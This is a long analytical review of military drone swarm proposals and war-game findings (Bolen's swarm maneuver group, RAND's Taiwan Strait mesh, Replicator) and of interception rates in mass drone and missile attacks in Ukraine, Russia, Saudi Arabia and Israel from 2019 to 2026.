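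The drones in this concept would fly ahead of the strike aircraft and jam the radars while those aircraft passed. They would not have to destroy anything. A jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer ten times closer needs only a hundredth of the power for the same effect. A small drone could therefore do a job that otherwise takes a large aircraft, if it survives long enough to get close. Filbert's precedent is the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, when American helicopters blinded and then destroyed Iraqi early-warning radars, and other aircraft flew through the gap.

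The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran three rounds of simulation for the team to test the concept. The simulations produced data equivalent to hundreds of swarm flights. After each round, the team revised the concept and took the results to a group of military advisers. Filbert's article, published in June 2016 as the work was finishing, gives no results.

The test is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon took the idea seriously, but not that it works. Simulation is an inexpensive way to compare formations and timings, but it can't show whether a small jammer would affect a real radar as expected, or whether the drones could still receive one another's signals while jamming. Filbert said engineers were only beginning to test the combination of jammers and autonomous swarms. He presented it as an addition to missiles and advanced aircraft, which he thought American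 forces relied on too heavily.

### The swarm maneuver group

In *Achtung-Swarm!*, US Army major John Bolen (2025) proposes a much larger formation, which he calls a swarm maneuver group. He argues that armies now use drones as they used tanks in the First World War, a few at a time in support of other troops, and that they should concentrate drones in formations able to fight deep in enemy territory. A swarm maneuver group would break up A2/AD defences from within so that crewed forces could enter.

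The smallest proposed formation is a regiment. A continental regiment would have 1,012 aircraft in nine subgroups, and a littoral regiment, meant for coasts, would have 728 craft, some travelling on or under the water. Three regiments would make a division and three divisions a corps, so a continental corps would have about 9,100 aircraft. Each regiment would support an ordinary army division.

Most of the striking power lies in the swarm groups, each made up of 100 cheap one-way attack drones. The enabling groups use more capable aircraft to help the swarm groups reach their targets. Some scout ahead, and others jam radars, relay messages or fire missiles from a distance. One group would probably use retired fighter jets, and another would let people redirect the rest. Dividing the roles this way keeps the costly sensors and radios off the drones that are certain to be destroyed. But it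 also makes the cheap drones depend on a much smaller number of expensive aircraft, which the enemy has good reason to shoot first.

Bolen describes three ways to use the formation. In a raid, the drones avoid strong defences and attack lightly protected parts of the enemy's command and supply system. He takes the idea from cavalry raids, including one in 1863 in which the Union colonel Benjamin Grierson led 1,700 horsemen through Confederate territory for 16 days and drew a division's worth of Confederate troops away from the main Union army's river crossing. In a saturation attack, the drones mass against an important, well-defended target, such as an airfield or an air-defence battery. In a forcible entry, when troops land against opposition, the drones fly ahead of the transports, ram missiles and aircraft that threaten the transports, and then guard the landing area.

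If one swarm group of 100 drones in the saturation attack reached the hypothetical battery together, the crew's 24 shots would stop about 19 and 81 would get through, far more than Bolen's own principle of using just enough force calls for. The difficulty is getting the drones to arrive together at the right moment, after a long flight over defended territory, with accurate information about where the battery is.

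The attacks that inspired this part of the proposal were small. Bolen cites Iran's 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, with 18 drones and several cruise missiles, and Ukraine's 2022 attack on the port of Sevastopol, with 16 aerial and naval drones. A continental regiment has more than fifty times as many aircraft as either attack had drones. He expects very heavy losses in a saturation attack but argues that even a failed one would deplete the defender's missiles, which later forces could exploit. This argument holds for a defender with only expensive interceptors, but much less for one with a cheap outer layer of defences.

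Bolen acknowledges that the technology does not yet match the theory. The first shortfall he lists is endurance, because raiding drones would have to stay in enemy territory for long periods. Unlike Grierson's horses, which could graze on the way, drones would need fuel cells, solar power or battery swaps in flight. The one-way drones in the swarm groups cannot be used for a second raid. He also wants better swarm software, faster ways to tell friend from foe, and more robust communications through space. His baseline for the software is DARPA's OFFSET programme, which he describes as working with swarms of up to 250 vehicles, about a quarter of a regiment.

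Bad weather would also weaken the formation, although it might hide it. National leaders would have to authorise the zones in which the drones could attack without human approval.

Bolen is less cautious in his claims about protection. He relies on speed, dispersion, unpredictable movement and hardened electronics, and concludes that "when employed en masse, the drone will always get through." The line echoes the British politician Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning that the bomber would always get through. Eight years later, Britain used radar and fighters to inflict losses too heavy for Germany to sustain its daylight bombing. Some bombers always got through, but the outcome of the campaign depended on how many, and the same is likely to be true of drones.

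Bolen presents the formation as a theory for debate and asks the services to test it in war games and computer simulations, then in small field experiments, and finally in large exercises. The figure of 1,012 is a design choice that no test results yet support.

### When to strike

*The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026), a CSIS study published in October, gives a broader reason for wanting swarms. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly for an army to gather its forces, which helps the defender. Jensen argues that drone swarms can restore the offence, but only when commanders pair them with a clear idea of how separate attacks add up to a successful campaign (an operational concept). The study explores how American forces could use swarms in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea.

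A formation that suited one of these regions could be useless in another. Short-range drones might be enough around Kaliningrad, but the South China Sea has few launch sites and requires long flights over water, which favours larger, more expensive aircraft.

Jensen (2023) argued in *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* that swarms work best when they move second. A few decoys or cheap drones provoke the enemy into revealing its defences, and the rest of the swarm then adjusts to what they have found. TRADOC's stimulate-see-strike follows the same logic. Jensen called Russia's mixed attacks on Ukraine a poor form of swarming because they were predictable and concentrated on fixed targets such as the power grid.

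Bolen wants groups stationed near the enemy and programmed in advance so that they can strike on the first day of a war, whereas Jensen would hold most of the drones back until the enemy has reacted. Striking early leaves the enemy less time to destroy the drones on the ground, while waiting gives better information about moving targets. That information is probably worth more against mobile air-defence batteries, but only if the drones survive the wait and their communications work.

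Jensen wrote that if the Pentagon could not connect its networks, share data with allies and redirect a swarm in flight, its swarms would be little more than overpriced artillery barrages. He also pointed out that carrying a munition over a long distance was still expensive, even though computing had become cheap. He therefore proposed releasing the drones closer to their targets, from forward bases or from larger aircraft and ships. But a cargo plane full of drones would have to stay out of the long-range defences' reach, so this moves the range problem to another aircraft without removing it.

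He called swarming "a proven form of warfare" with a long history, but that history is of horse archers and other human swarms, not autonomous drones.

### A mesh over the Taiwan Strait

Supporters of swarms often cite a RAND simulation of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020) proposed a "targeting mesh", a large group of drones that share what they detect and pass target locations to other weapons. According to Bolen's summary, 500 drones spread over 10,000 square kilometres of the Taiwan Strait at 30,000 feet (about 9,100 metres) and guided Harpoon anti-ship missiles. The defenders destroyed more than 70 per cent of the simulated Chinese fleet.

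The simulation tested drone surveillance for missile attacks on ships, so the 70 per cent figure does not measure how well a swarm can saturate air defences. The drones were also not very cheap. The larger type was the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a reusable jet, and the smaller was about a tenth of its size.

The mesh was resilient because it had so many drones. Spreading 500 drones over 10,000 square kilometres gives one per 20 square kilometres, or about 4.5 kilometres between neighbours in an even grid. RAND's later work assumed that neighbours would have to communicate over at most 10 kilometres. A perfect grid at that spacing needs only about 100 drones to cover the same area, so the mesh could in theory lose four fifths of its drones and stay connected, provided the rest spread out again. That margin is large, although real losses would leave uneven gaps and good surveillance may need closer spacing.

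At 30,000 feet the drones would also be exposed to Chinese radar. Allowing for the bending of radio waves, a radar antenna 16 metres above the ground has a line of sight to an aircraft at that height from about 410 kilometres away, and the strait is less than half as wide. Hamilton and Ochmanek's preliminary answer to fire from Chinese batteries was a strategy of "pure saturation", in which the attacker keeps replacing losses until the enemy runs out of interceptors, provided the drones and their launches are cheap enough.

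With invented figures of 2,000 enemy interceptors and a 0.8 chance that each destroys a drone, the swarm would lose about 1,600 drones by the time the magazines were empty. Replacing them over a week would take fewer than ten launches an hour. The drones' limited endurance would require far more. Bolen gives the two types 8.9 and 5.6 hours over the target area, so keeping 500 there around the clock would take between 56 and 89 launches an hour even if the enemy never fired. The drones can land and fly again, but crews would have to recover, refuel and relaunch roughly one a minute while Chinese missiles attacked their bases.

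Hamilton and Ochmanek expected such aircraft to fly useful missions without runways from up to 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 kilometres) away. That is enough to reach the strait from Okinawa but not from Guam.

The simulation may also understate the effect of jamming. Its drones flew high and over water, which helped them stay in contact. Bolen reports the study's caveat that jammers would work better against drones flying lower or over land. A similar mesh used to find batteries on the Chinese mainland would face those conditions.

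### Later war games

Two years after the RAND report, Ochmanek described newer simulations, some run with the US Air Force, in which the drones played a more direct part in defeating air defences. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* gives the fullest account. About 1,000 fast drones flew over Taiwan and the strait ahead of crewed aircraft, and looked like F-35 fighters on radar. A Chinese S-400 crew would see its screens fill with possible targets. It could use up expensive missiles on the drones or let them keep locating ships and aircraft for others to attack. The crewed fighters could keep their radars off and hide among the drones.

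This is closer to the argument for saturation than the 2020 simulation, although the drones still support the crewed aircraft and their missiles. It also gives the defender a dilemma, since ignoring the cheap targets is harmful too. But Ochmanek said only that the drones were "potentially exhausting" the enemy's magazines.

Ochmanek admitted that the officials who judged one Air Force war game were sceptical of "all the magic we were invoking" for the mesh. When one of them asked who would command hundreds of drones, he compared the task to managing 10,000 Uber drivers in Manhattan, which software already does. The comparison is useful for workload, but Uber drivers are not being jammed or shot at, and each can deal with a surprise alone. RAND examined jamming separately, testing eight classes of radio against several threats, and Ochmanek was confident that drones within 10 kilometres of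 one another could stay connected using equipment already on sale.

In the Air Force's own 2020 war game, a drone mesh was also credited with an important part in defeating the invasion. Most of the drones acted as sensors, and a few carried weapons for use against small ships. Later reports called the victory "pyrrhic" because the American side lost so many people and so much equipment. RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023) describes related simulations by Lieutenant General Clint Hinote, then a senior Air Force planner, and RAND researchers. In those simulations, the network kept working after it lost individual drones.

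War games like these are useful for finding what a plan depends on. They are weak evidence about whether a technology will work, because the players or judges have to assume that it does to see what follows. RAND and the Air Force also worked together on several of the games, so the agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

CNAS ran a separate tabletop exercise on drones in a war over Taiwan. Its report, *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), concluded that drones could perform key missions for all sides, but also cited its companion study of Ukraine, which called drones an evolution in warfare and not yet a revolution. The Maritime Executive's *Study* quotes the CNAS finding that China is better placed to use the drones it already has. Distance explains much of this advantage, since a slow drone could reach Taiwan from the mainland in under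 an hour but would need more than three from Okinawa.

The same think tank has since promoted a Taiwanese defence known as Hellscape. In *Hellscape Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) describe it through a fictional scenario set in 2029, which illustrates the plan but does not test it. Hundreds of cheap attack drones, mixed with decoys and anti-ship cruise missiles, approach an invasion fleet in waves from every direction, and the escorting ships fire at everything until their magazines run low. The drones do saturate the fleet's defences in this scenario, but the escorts are steaming towards the launchers, so the drones avoid much of the long flight and searching that an attack on batteries deep inside China would require.

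The table compares the proposals that describe a particular force or test.

| Proposal | Main task of the drones | Number of drones | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test, 2015–2016 | Jamming radars ahead of a strike | Not given | Partly or fully autonomous | Three rounds of simulation, no results in the 2016 account |
| Swarm maneuver group | Raids, saturation, support for landings | 1,012 or 728 in a regiment | Software, with people able to redirect groups | Historical examples and others' trials |
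| Taiwan Strait mesh, 2020 | Locating ships for missiles | 500 | Drones share data in a mesh | Simulation |
| Larger Taiwan mesh | Sensing, hiding crewed aircraft, drawing fire | 1,000 | Software within the mesh | Simulation |
| Air Force war game, 2020 | Mostly sensing | Not given | Highly autonomous mesh | War game |
| Hellscape | Attacking ships in waves | Hundreds | Not given | Scenario |

### Chinese swarm concepts

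*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), by the American research organisation CNA, examines what Chinese military experts wrote between 2020 and 2024. CNA concludes that the Chinese military is exploring uncrewed systems and testing swarm technology for a possible invasion of Taiwan, and that recent wars have increased its interest.

The same Chinese experts are studying how other armed forces use drones so that China can develop defences against them. This affects every American proposal in the table, because the simulations tend to give the defender today's weapons even though China is preparing for swarms. Russia learned to stop most GMLRS rockets within three years of first facing them, and China could have at least that long to prepare before any war.

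Military journals are better evidence of what an armed force is thinking about than of what it can do. In its account of the war games, The War Zone judged that China had arguably made more progress than the United States in fielding such systems, but noted that it was relying only on public information.

### Drones as a multiplier

Bronk and Watling propose a more modest role for cheap drones in their 2025 study of how European armies and air forces could break Russian air defences. They recommend investing in one-way attack drones, loitering munitions and decoys that armies can launch from the ground to suppress the defences, provoke them into revealing themselves and sometimes strike them. But they call these systems a "lethality multiplier" for artillery and air-launched weapons "rather than a substitute". They would spend most of the money on larger stocks of long-range missiles and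 rockets, and on the electronic attack, special forces and satellites that Europe now gets from the United States.

If ten powerful missiles arrive alone at the hypothetical battery, the crew can fire twice at each, and an average of 0.4 get through. If thirty cheap drones arrive with them and the crew cannot tell the drones from the missiles, the 24 shots are spread over forty targets. An average of 5.2 missiles then get through, thirteen times as many. An average of 15.6 drones also get through, but the increase in missiles does not depend on the drones hitting anything.

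If the crew can recognise the missiles, the effect largely disappears, because it fires its first 20 shots at them and again only 0.4 get through on average. Nearly 27 of the 30 drones also arrive, but whether that matters depends on what a small warhead can do to the target. A slow drone looks different from a fast missile on radar, so convincing decoys may be more useful in this role than armed drones. That is one reason Bronk and Watling recommend buying purpose-built aerial decoys.

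Drones might be a substitute for missiles against a battery that stays in a known position, because small warheads are enough for some parts of an air defence. A radar antenna is fragile, and twenty hits with 50-kilogram warheads could disable a battery without missiles. The judgement that drones are no substitute is stronger for batteries that move every few hours, which cheap drones on preset courses would usually miss.

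The two positions are also fairly close, because Bolen, Filbert and RAND do not expect drones to win alone. Bolen's groups are meant to enable crewed forces, Filbert's jammers to open a path for aircraft, and RAND's mesh to guide missiles. The two sides disagree about how large a share of the budget and the fighting drones should have, and there is little evidence to settle the question. Bronk and Watling point out that NATO has no suitable exercise for practising a combined land and air campaign against air defences, and so no good way to test what such a campaign needs, and they recommend creating such an exercise.

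### Replicator and its successors

The largest American attempt to buy such drones in quantity was Replicator. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of low-cost autonomous systems within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), it was meant to spread American combat power over many cheap platforms, make that power harder to destroy, and force China to use expensive interceptors against inexpensive targets. A speaker at a Brookings event (2025) recalled that swarming was a possibility from the start, but that the systems could also operate individually.

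The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025). MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract. The hundreds delivered would not fill one of Bolen's continental regiments even if they were all suitable aircraft, and the purchases also included boats and counter-drone systems.

Money for the drones themselves was probably not the main obstacle. At the invented price of $100,000 each, 1,012 drones would cost about $101 million, while the Pentagon asked to move $300 million to Replicator from other programmes in 2023 and received another $200 million from Congress for 2024. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Responsible Statecraft, some systems were unreliable, some cost too much or took too long to build in quantity, and some were unfinished or only ideas when the Pentagon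 chose them. The Pentagon also had trouble buying software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

The Pentagon picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control, and an official said the second round of purchases would probably concentrate on helping systems work together. But the Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that swarming would probably need further advances in artificial intelligence, communications or both. It also questioned whether the chosen systems had the range for the Pacific or could cope with its weather. The Pentagon's inspector general had been investigating this since 2024.

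Replicator no longer exists in its original form. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its second phase, which buys defences against small drones, to a new task force that made its first purchase in January 2026. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the Replicator portfolio had gone to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. Britain made a similar promise in its 2026 defence investment plan, to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". RUSI quotes this phrase and complains that people who invoke swarms often have little idea of what is possible today.

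The new American group may have far more to spend. According to Puresource News, the White House requested $54.6 billion for it in the 2027 budget, about 240 times its initial 2026 allocation of $225.9 million. Only $1 billion of that request was in the regular budget. Nearly all the rest depended on a separate budget bill, and the group would have up to five years to commit that money.

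## Mass drone and missile attacks in recent wars

In Ukraine and the Middle East, attackers have fired far larger salvos than any used in field tests, mostly at power stations, refineries, cities and air bases. Only some attacks have aimed to disable the air defences themselves. Defenders usually report stopping more than four fifths of the drones but still suffer serious damage. Ballistic missiles get through much more often, especially when the defender runs short of the few interceptors that can stop them.

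### Russia's salvos to the end of 2025

Jensen and Atalan write in *Russia's Massed Strikes* that Russia launches smaller strikes on Ukraine almost every day and periodically combines drones with cruise and ballistic missiles in a large salvo. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* counts 157 salvos from September 2022 to mid-2025. The average salvo grew from about 100 weapons in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, and the usual gap between salvos shrank from a month to eight days. Jensen and Atalan put the 2025 average at nearly 370 weapons as of September.

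The number of weapons Russia fires depends on politics as well as production. In August 2025, during talks with President Trump, Russia launched around 3,300 drones and missiles, down from over 6,300 in July. It went 38 days without a major salvo, then fired more than 800 weapons in one September weekend, killing at least four civilians and setting fire to the Cabinet of Ministers building in Kyiv.

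Since September 2024 the salvos have consisted mostly of drones. Using Ukrainian Air Force data, CSIS found that Russia averaged about 130 Shahed launches a week before that month and reached about 1,100 a week within six months. Weekly hits rose to about 110, nearly ten times the previous year's average. About one drone in ten therefore hit something at the peak, and the earlier share must have been similar, so hits rose mainly because Russia launched more drones.

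CSIS reports that the hit rate had nearly doubled to 20 per cent by summer 2025, and attributes the increase to overlapping flight paths, staggered timing and drones that flew higher. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025, or 17 per cent.

The biggest attacks did not always have the highest hit rates. On 9 July 2025 Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles. CSIS says most of them were aimed at Kyiv, but Meduza's *Russia launches record 728 drones at Ukraine, targeting western city* (2025) quotes the Ukrainian Air Force naming Lutsk, a much smaller city in the north-west, as the main target. The Air Force said it had destroyed 711 of the drones (98 per cent) and all seven cruise missiles. It did not claim to have shot down any of the six Kinzhals,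 which are much faster ballistic missiles.

### Larger and faster attacks in 2026

On 23–24 March 2026 Russia launched 948 drones in 24 hours, the largest single-day drone attack of the war up to then, according to ACLED's *Witold Stupnicki on Russia’s largest drone attack on Ukraine* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russia fires 426 missiles and drones at Ukraine overnight* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 365 of 392 drones and all 23 cruise missiles in the overnight wave. The totals imply that it stopped only two of the other eleven missiles. Six missiles and 27 drones struck 22 places. A rare daytime wave of 556 drones followed, of which Ukraine stopped 541, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026). The two waves killed seven people, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia launches nearly 1,000 drones in one of war's largest assaults*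 (2026).

Three attacks in October were smaller but in some respects did more harm. The figures for 7 October come from NV's *Russia hits 18 locations across Ukraine despite air defenses neutralizing 161 targets* (2026) and DeCamp's *'Massive' Russian Attack on Ukraine Kills at Least 25* (2026). Those for the other two come from the Ukrainian news digest h.ua, in *Масована атака РФ 15 жовтня* (2026) and *Удар РФ по Києву в ніч на 22 жовтня* (2026). Nearly all the launch and interception figures came originally from the Ukrainian Air Force.

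| Attack in 2026 | Launched | Reported stopped | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 March | 948 drones, 34 missiles | 906 drones, 25 missiles | 7 deaths, at least 50 injuries |
| 7 October | 130 drones, dozens of missiles | 161 drones and missiles together | At least 25 deaths |
| 15 October | 580 drones, 2 missiles | 536 drones | 11 deaths, over 600,000 people without power |
| 22 October | 210 drones, unstated number of missiles | 181 drones, reportedly no missiles | 1 death, 22 injuries, a main Kyiv bridge closed |

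Most of the people killed on 7 October were in one apartment block in Pryluky, in northern Ukraine, though Russia said it had been aiming at an industrial site. A few weapons can therefore cause most of the deaths in an attack, whatever happens to the other weapons.

Russia launched 6,421 drones in November, 44 per cent of them with jet engines, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, from the anonymous newsletter Owl Insight (2026). Ukraine reported stopping 82 per cent of all the drones. The newsletter's totals work out at 73 per cent of the jet drones stopped and 89 per cent of the others. For the week of 22–28 November, h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) gives 77 per cent for jet drones and 91 per cent for slower ones.

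In both sets of figures, a jet drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through as a slower one. The comparison is useful because the same defence faced both kinds in the same weeks. But it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, since jet drones can also fly higher and the slower group includes decoys.

Ukraine has far more trouble stopping ballistic missiles than slow drones. *Ukraine’s sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) reports that mobile gun teams and interceptor drones catch most slow drones, but that defences against ballistic missiles are still inadequate. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions of ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to late November. That figure comes from the Air Force, which does not publish the number of launches. OSINT Frontline Data Lab, a Ukrainian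 research group, estimated 331 launches over 83 days.

Part of the reason is the missiles' speed. A ballistic missile dives steeply at several times the speed of sound, which leaves defenders minutes or even seconds to respond, according to the Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can intercept the main types of ballistic missile.

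The shortage of Patriot interceptors probably explains more of the low 8 per cent rate. President Zelensky said Ukraine needed to stop about 150 ballistic missiles a month but received about 150 interceptors a year (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). At twelve a month, Ukraine would have received about 33 during the 83 days. Without others in stock, it could have stopped only a tenth of the 331 missiles, even if every interceptor had destroyed one. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that Patriot fails when crews can fire it.

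### What an interception rate leaves out

A single interception rate for a mixed attack does not show which weapons got through. If a defender stops 190 of 200 drones and 2 of 20 ballistic missiles, the overall rate is 87 per cent. But the ten remaining drones, with 50-kilogram warheads, deliver 500 kilograms of explosive, while the eighteen remaining missiles, with 500-kilogram warheads, deliver 9,000. The missiles make up about a tenth of the salvo but deliver 95 per cent of the explosive that arrives.

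Damage can also rise while the interception rate rises. Stopping 90 per cent of 200 drones lets 20 through, while stopping 95 per cent of 1,000 lets 50 through.

Decoys make a defence look better than it is, because they count towards the total number of drones but few can do much damage. If a third of the 5,131 drones that Russia launched in December 2025 were decoys, and only armed drones hit anything, then the hit rate was about 26 per cent for armed drones, compared with 17 per cent for all drones. Ukraine also counts drones as stopped if it believes jamming diverted them, but some of those may simply have failed. Debris from intercepted weapons can also cause damage. On 15 October 2026, Russian weapons struck 31 places and debris fell on another 11.

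The interception rate also does not measure the defender's remaining endurance or supply of interceptors. Jensen and Atalan note that Ukraine was stopping about 85 per cent of all drones and missiles in 2025, but nightly alarms still exhausted civilians and crews. According to a Financial Times report cited by NV, by late 2026 the Pentagon was delaying about 60 Patriot interceptors for Ukraine, some of which European governments had already paid for.

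The reported numbers may be unreliable because both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and outside observers can check impacts more easily than launches. Owl Insight's monthly totals, for example, list at least 159 Russian missiles launched in November 2026 and at least 194 shot down, which cannot both be complete. Its drone totals, however, are consistent with one another and roughly agree with the weekly figures.

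### Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia

By late 2026 Ukraine was probably launching more long-range drones than Russia. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up the Russian Defence Ministry's daily reports and finds more than 122,000 drones shot down over Russian regions and nearby seas in 2026. The daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to 537 in November. The ministry claimed 1,441 on the night of 17 November.

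Nobody can calculate an interception rate from these numbers, because the ministry reports only drones shot down and Ukraine does not say how many it launches. The 15,848 drones Russia claimed in November would mean that about 160 got through if it stopped 99 per cent, or about 1,760 if it stopped 90 per cent. Owl Insight considers the Russian figures heavily manipulated, since videos keep showing targets that Ukrainian drones have hit.

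The 10 per cent figure often cited in discussions of Ukraine's attacks comes from a December 2025 RUSI paper on air-defence production. Ukrainian officers told RUSI's researchers in October 2025 that when they sent 100 to 150 drones against a well-protected target, about ten arrived, or 7 to 10 per cent. The drones' small warheads often did negligible damage. Data from Ukraine's armed forces gave a similar result for the whole campaign, with less than 10 per cent of munitions reaching a target and fewer having an effect. The headline of Militarnyi's press version, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, could suggest that the figure counts only drones that had already got past the defences, but it is a share of all those sent.

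At the paper's prices of $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, a salvo of that size costs $2 million to $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that arrives. This is poor value if the drone breaks something that workers can fix in a day.

Ukraine has done better by choosing its targets. Russia has too many refineries, factories and depots to defend them all, so Ukraine looks for undefended ones that contain something flammable. RUSI reports that to attack protected sites, Ukraine has often had to send more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defences in a sector before firing cruise missiles or larger drones. This is direct evidence that saturation can work, though the drones mainly clear the way for heavier weapons. RUSI adds that such complex attacks can rarely be repeated.

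Plichta's study of Ukraine's drone attacks from June 2022 to January 2025 found that they had severely harmed Russia even though its air defences could shoot the drones down. The campaign has since grown. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) counts oil and gas sites as nearly half of that month's recorded targets and says the attacks affected around 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. Some of that capacity may have kept working, since a refinery can shut one unit and run the rest.

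Evidence for a single night can be incomplete, and the statements below about the attack of 16 November don't include the number of drones that got through. Russia claimed to have intercepted 1,336 drones. Moscow's mayor said that about 600 had flown towards the region and that crews had shot down 191 as they approached the city. According to Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026), Ukraine also targeted the Kerch Bridge to Crimea, where the Kremlin admitted only "insignificant damage".

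RUSI's figure is also a year old. Russia may have improved its defences since then, but it also has far more drones to stop. Militarnyi reports that Russian Buk launchers often carry only one or two missiles. The 10 per cent figure is a reasonable estimate for well-defended targets in 2025, but it is doubtful that it applies to all targets in late 2026.

### Abqaiq, 2019

The 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia shows how much a small salvo can do when the defence does not respond in time. On 14 September, drones and cruise missiles struck the oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the oil field at Khurais. The Saudi defence ministry counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, three of which fell short. It announced no interceptions, so 22 of the 25 weapons (88 per cent) seem to have reached their targets.

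The attack stopped about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production, roughly 5 per cent of the world's supply. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Most of the lost production returned within weeks.

Saudi Arabia had modern air defences, including Patriot batteries, but had arranged them largely to stop missiles from Yemen, to the south. The ministry said these weapons had come from the north. They flew low, so a ground radar would have had little time to detect them even if it had been pointed the right way. Twenty-five weapons would barely exceed the hypothetical battery's 24 shots, and there is no sign that Saudi crews fired nearly that many. The attack is good evidence for the value of surprise and precision, but provides little evidence about saturation.

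### Iran's attacks on Israel, 2024 and 2025

Israel had time to prepare for Iran's attack of 13 April 2024. It counted about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, and claimed that it and its partners had stopped 99 per cent of them. American officials later told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own and that at least nine had hit two air bases. If so, about 15 per cent of the working ballistic missiles got through. The bases suffered only light damage.

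The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, which draws on interviews with American personnel, describes the defence against the drones unusually well. Planners guessed which way the drones would fly and put twelve fighters in three corridors. Pilots searched with radar, then used an infrared camera to check that each slow object was a drone and not a car on a desert road.

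Eight of the first twelve fighters carried eight missiles each and the other four carried six, for a total of 88. The interviewees recalled more than 200 drones, so these aircraft could not have stopped the attack alone even if every missile had hit. They ran out of missiles within 20 minutes and passed their targets to other jets waiting on alert. The drones were so slow that the pilots could also let some go past, then turn round and catch up with them.

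On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles and no drones. The missiles took roughly 12 minutes to arrive, and Israel said it had stopped most of them. Independent analysts counted more than thirty impacts in satellite images of Nevatim air base, though Israel may have let some missiles fall where they would do little harm. The base kept operating, and the only reported death was a Palestinian man's in the West Bank.

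In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel counted about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones launched by Iran, and said it had stopped 86 per cent of the missiles and more than 99 per cent of the drones. The missiles that got through killed about thirty people. American crews helped with the defence and, according to press reports, fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, a large part of the US stock. The defence also faced smaller salvos once Israel had begun destroying Iran's launchers.

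### Iran's attacks in the 2026 war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired at Israel, American forces and Gulf states. Its missile attacks on American forces soon fell sharply, but its attacks on the Gulf states continued.

The United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in the first five weeks. If crews fired two at each target, they engaged about 850 targets, but the number fired does not show how many they hit. According to the Associated Press, the Pentagon said it still had a deep arsenal. But the shortage of interceptors weakened the defence of other countries, including Ukraine, whether or not Iran's missiles reached their targets in the Gulf.

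These figures aren't enough to calculate the share of Iran's weapons that got through. A single rate for the whole war would also be hard to interpret, because it would combine attacks on Israel, which has several layers of missile defence, with attacks on Gulf states, which had different defences and are much closer to Iran.

### Numbers, speed, warning and allied help

More launches produce more hits, but Ukraine's national totals do not show the sharp jump in hits that the hypothetical battery suffered after its 24th target. Ukraine stopped a higher share of drones in the record attack of March 2026 than in the average month. The pace of the daytime wave helps explain this. Its 556 drones arrived over nine hours, about one a minute across the whole country, while the hypothetical battery faced forty in one minute. Some Ukrainian crews may well have been overwhelmed for a few minutes without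 a visible change in the national figure.

Speed has a clearer effect. In November 2026, jet drones got through about two and a half times as often as slower ones. Ballistic missiles are faster still. Ukraine stopped 8 per cent of them in autumn 2026, while Israel reported stopping 86 per cent in June 2025. Speed alone cannot explain this difference, because Iran's missiles travel farther and therefore arrive faster than Russia's Iskanders. The Iskander can manoeuvre in flight, which makes it harder to hit, but Israel's larger supply of suitable interceptors probably matters more.

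Warning time depends on the weapon's speed, the distance it travels and how early it is detected. Iran's ballistic missiles take about 12 minutes to reach Israel, long enough to send people to shelters and alert every battery. A Russian missile fired at Ukraine from just across the border can leave much less time. A drone flying 1,000 kilometres at 180 kilometres per hour takes more than five hours, which in April 2024 gave defending pilots time to fire their missiles, rearm and return. Saudi Arabia had almost no useful warning in 2019, even though the incoming weapons flew slowly, because nobody detected them early enough.

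Allies helped Israel directly with aircraft, ships and missile batteries, as well as supplies. According to the American account of April 2024, this help was poorly coordinated, with US and Israeli pilots using separate radio frequencies and debris from intercepted missiles falling through the corridors where American jets were returning to base. Ukraine's allies provide weapons and information but do not shoot down missiles over Ukraine. Its defence therefore depends on deliveries, and a delay in Washington can lower the interception rate even if Russia's attacks do not change.

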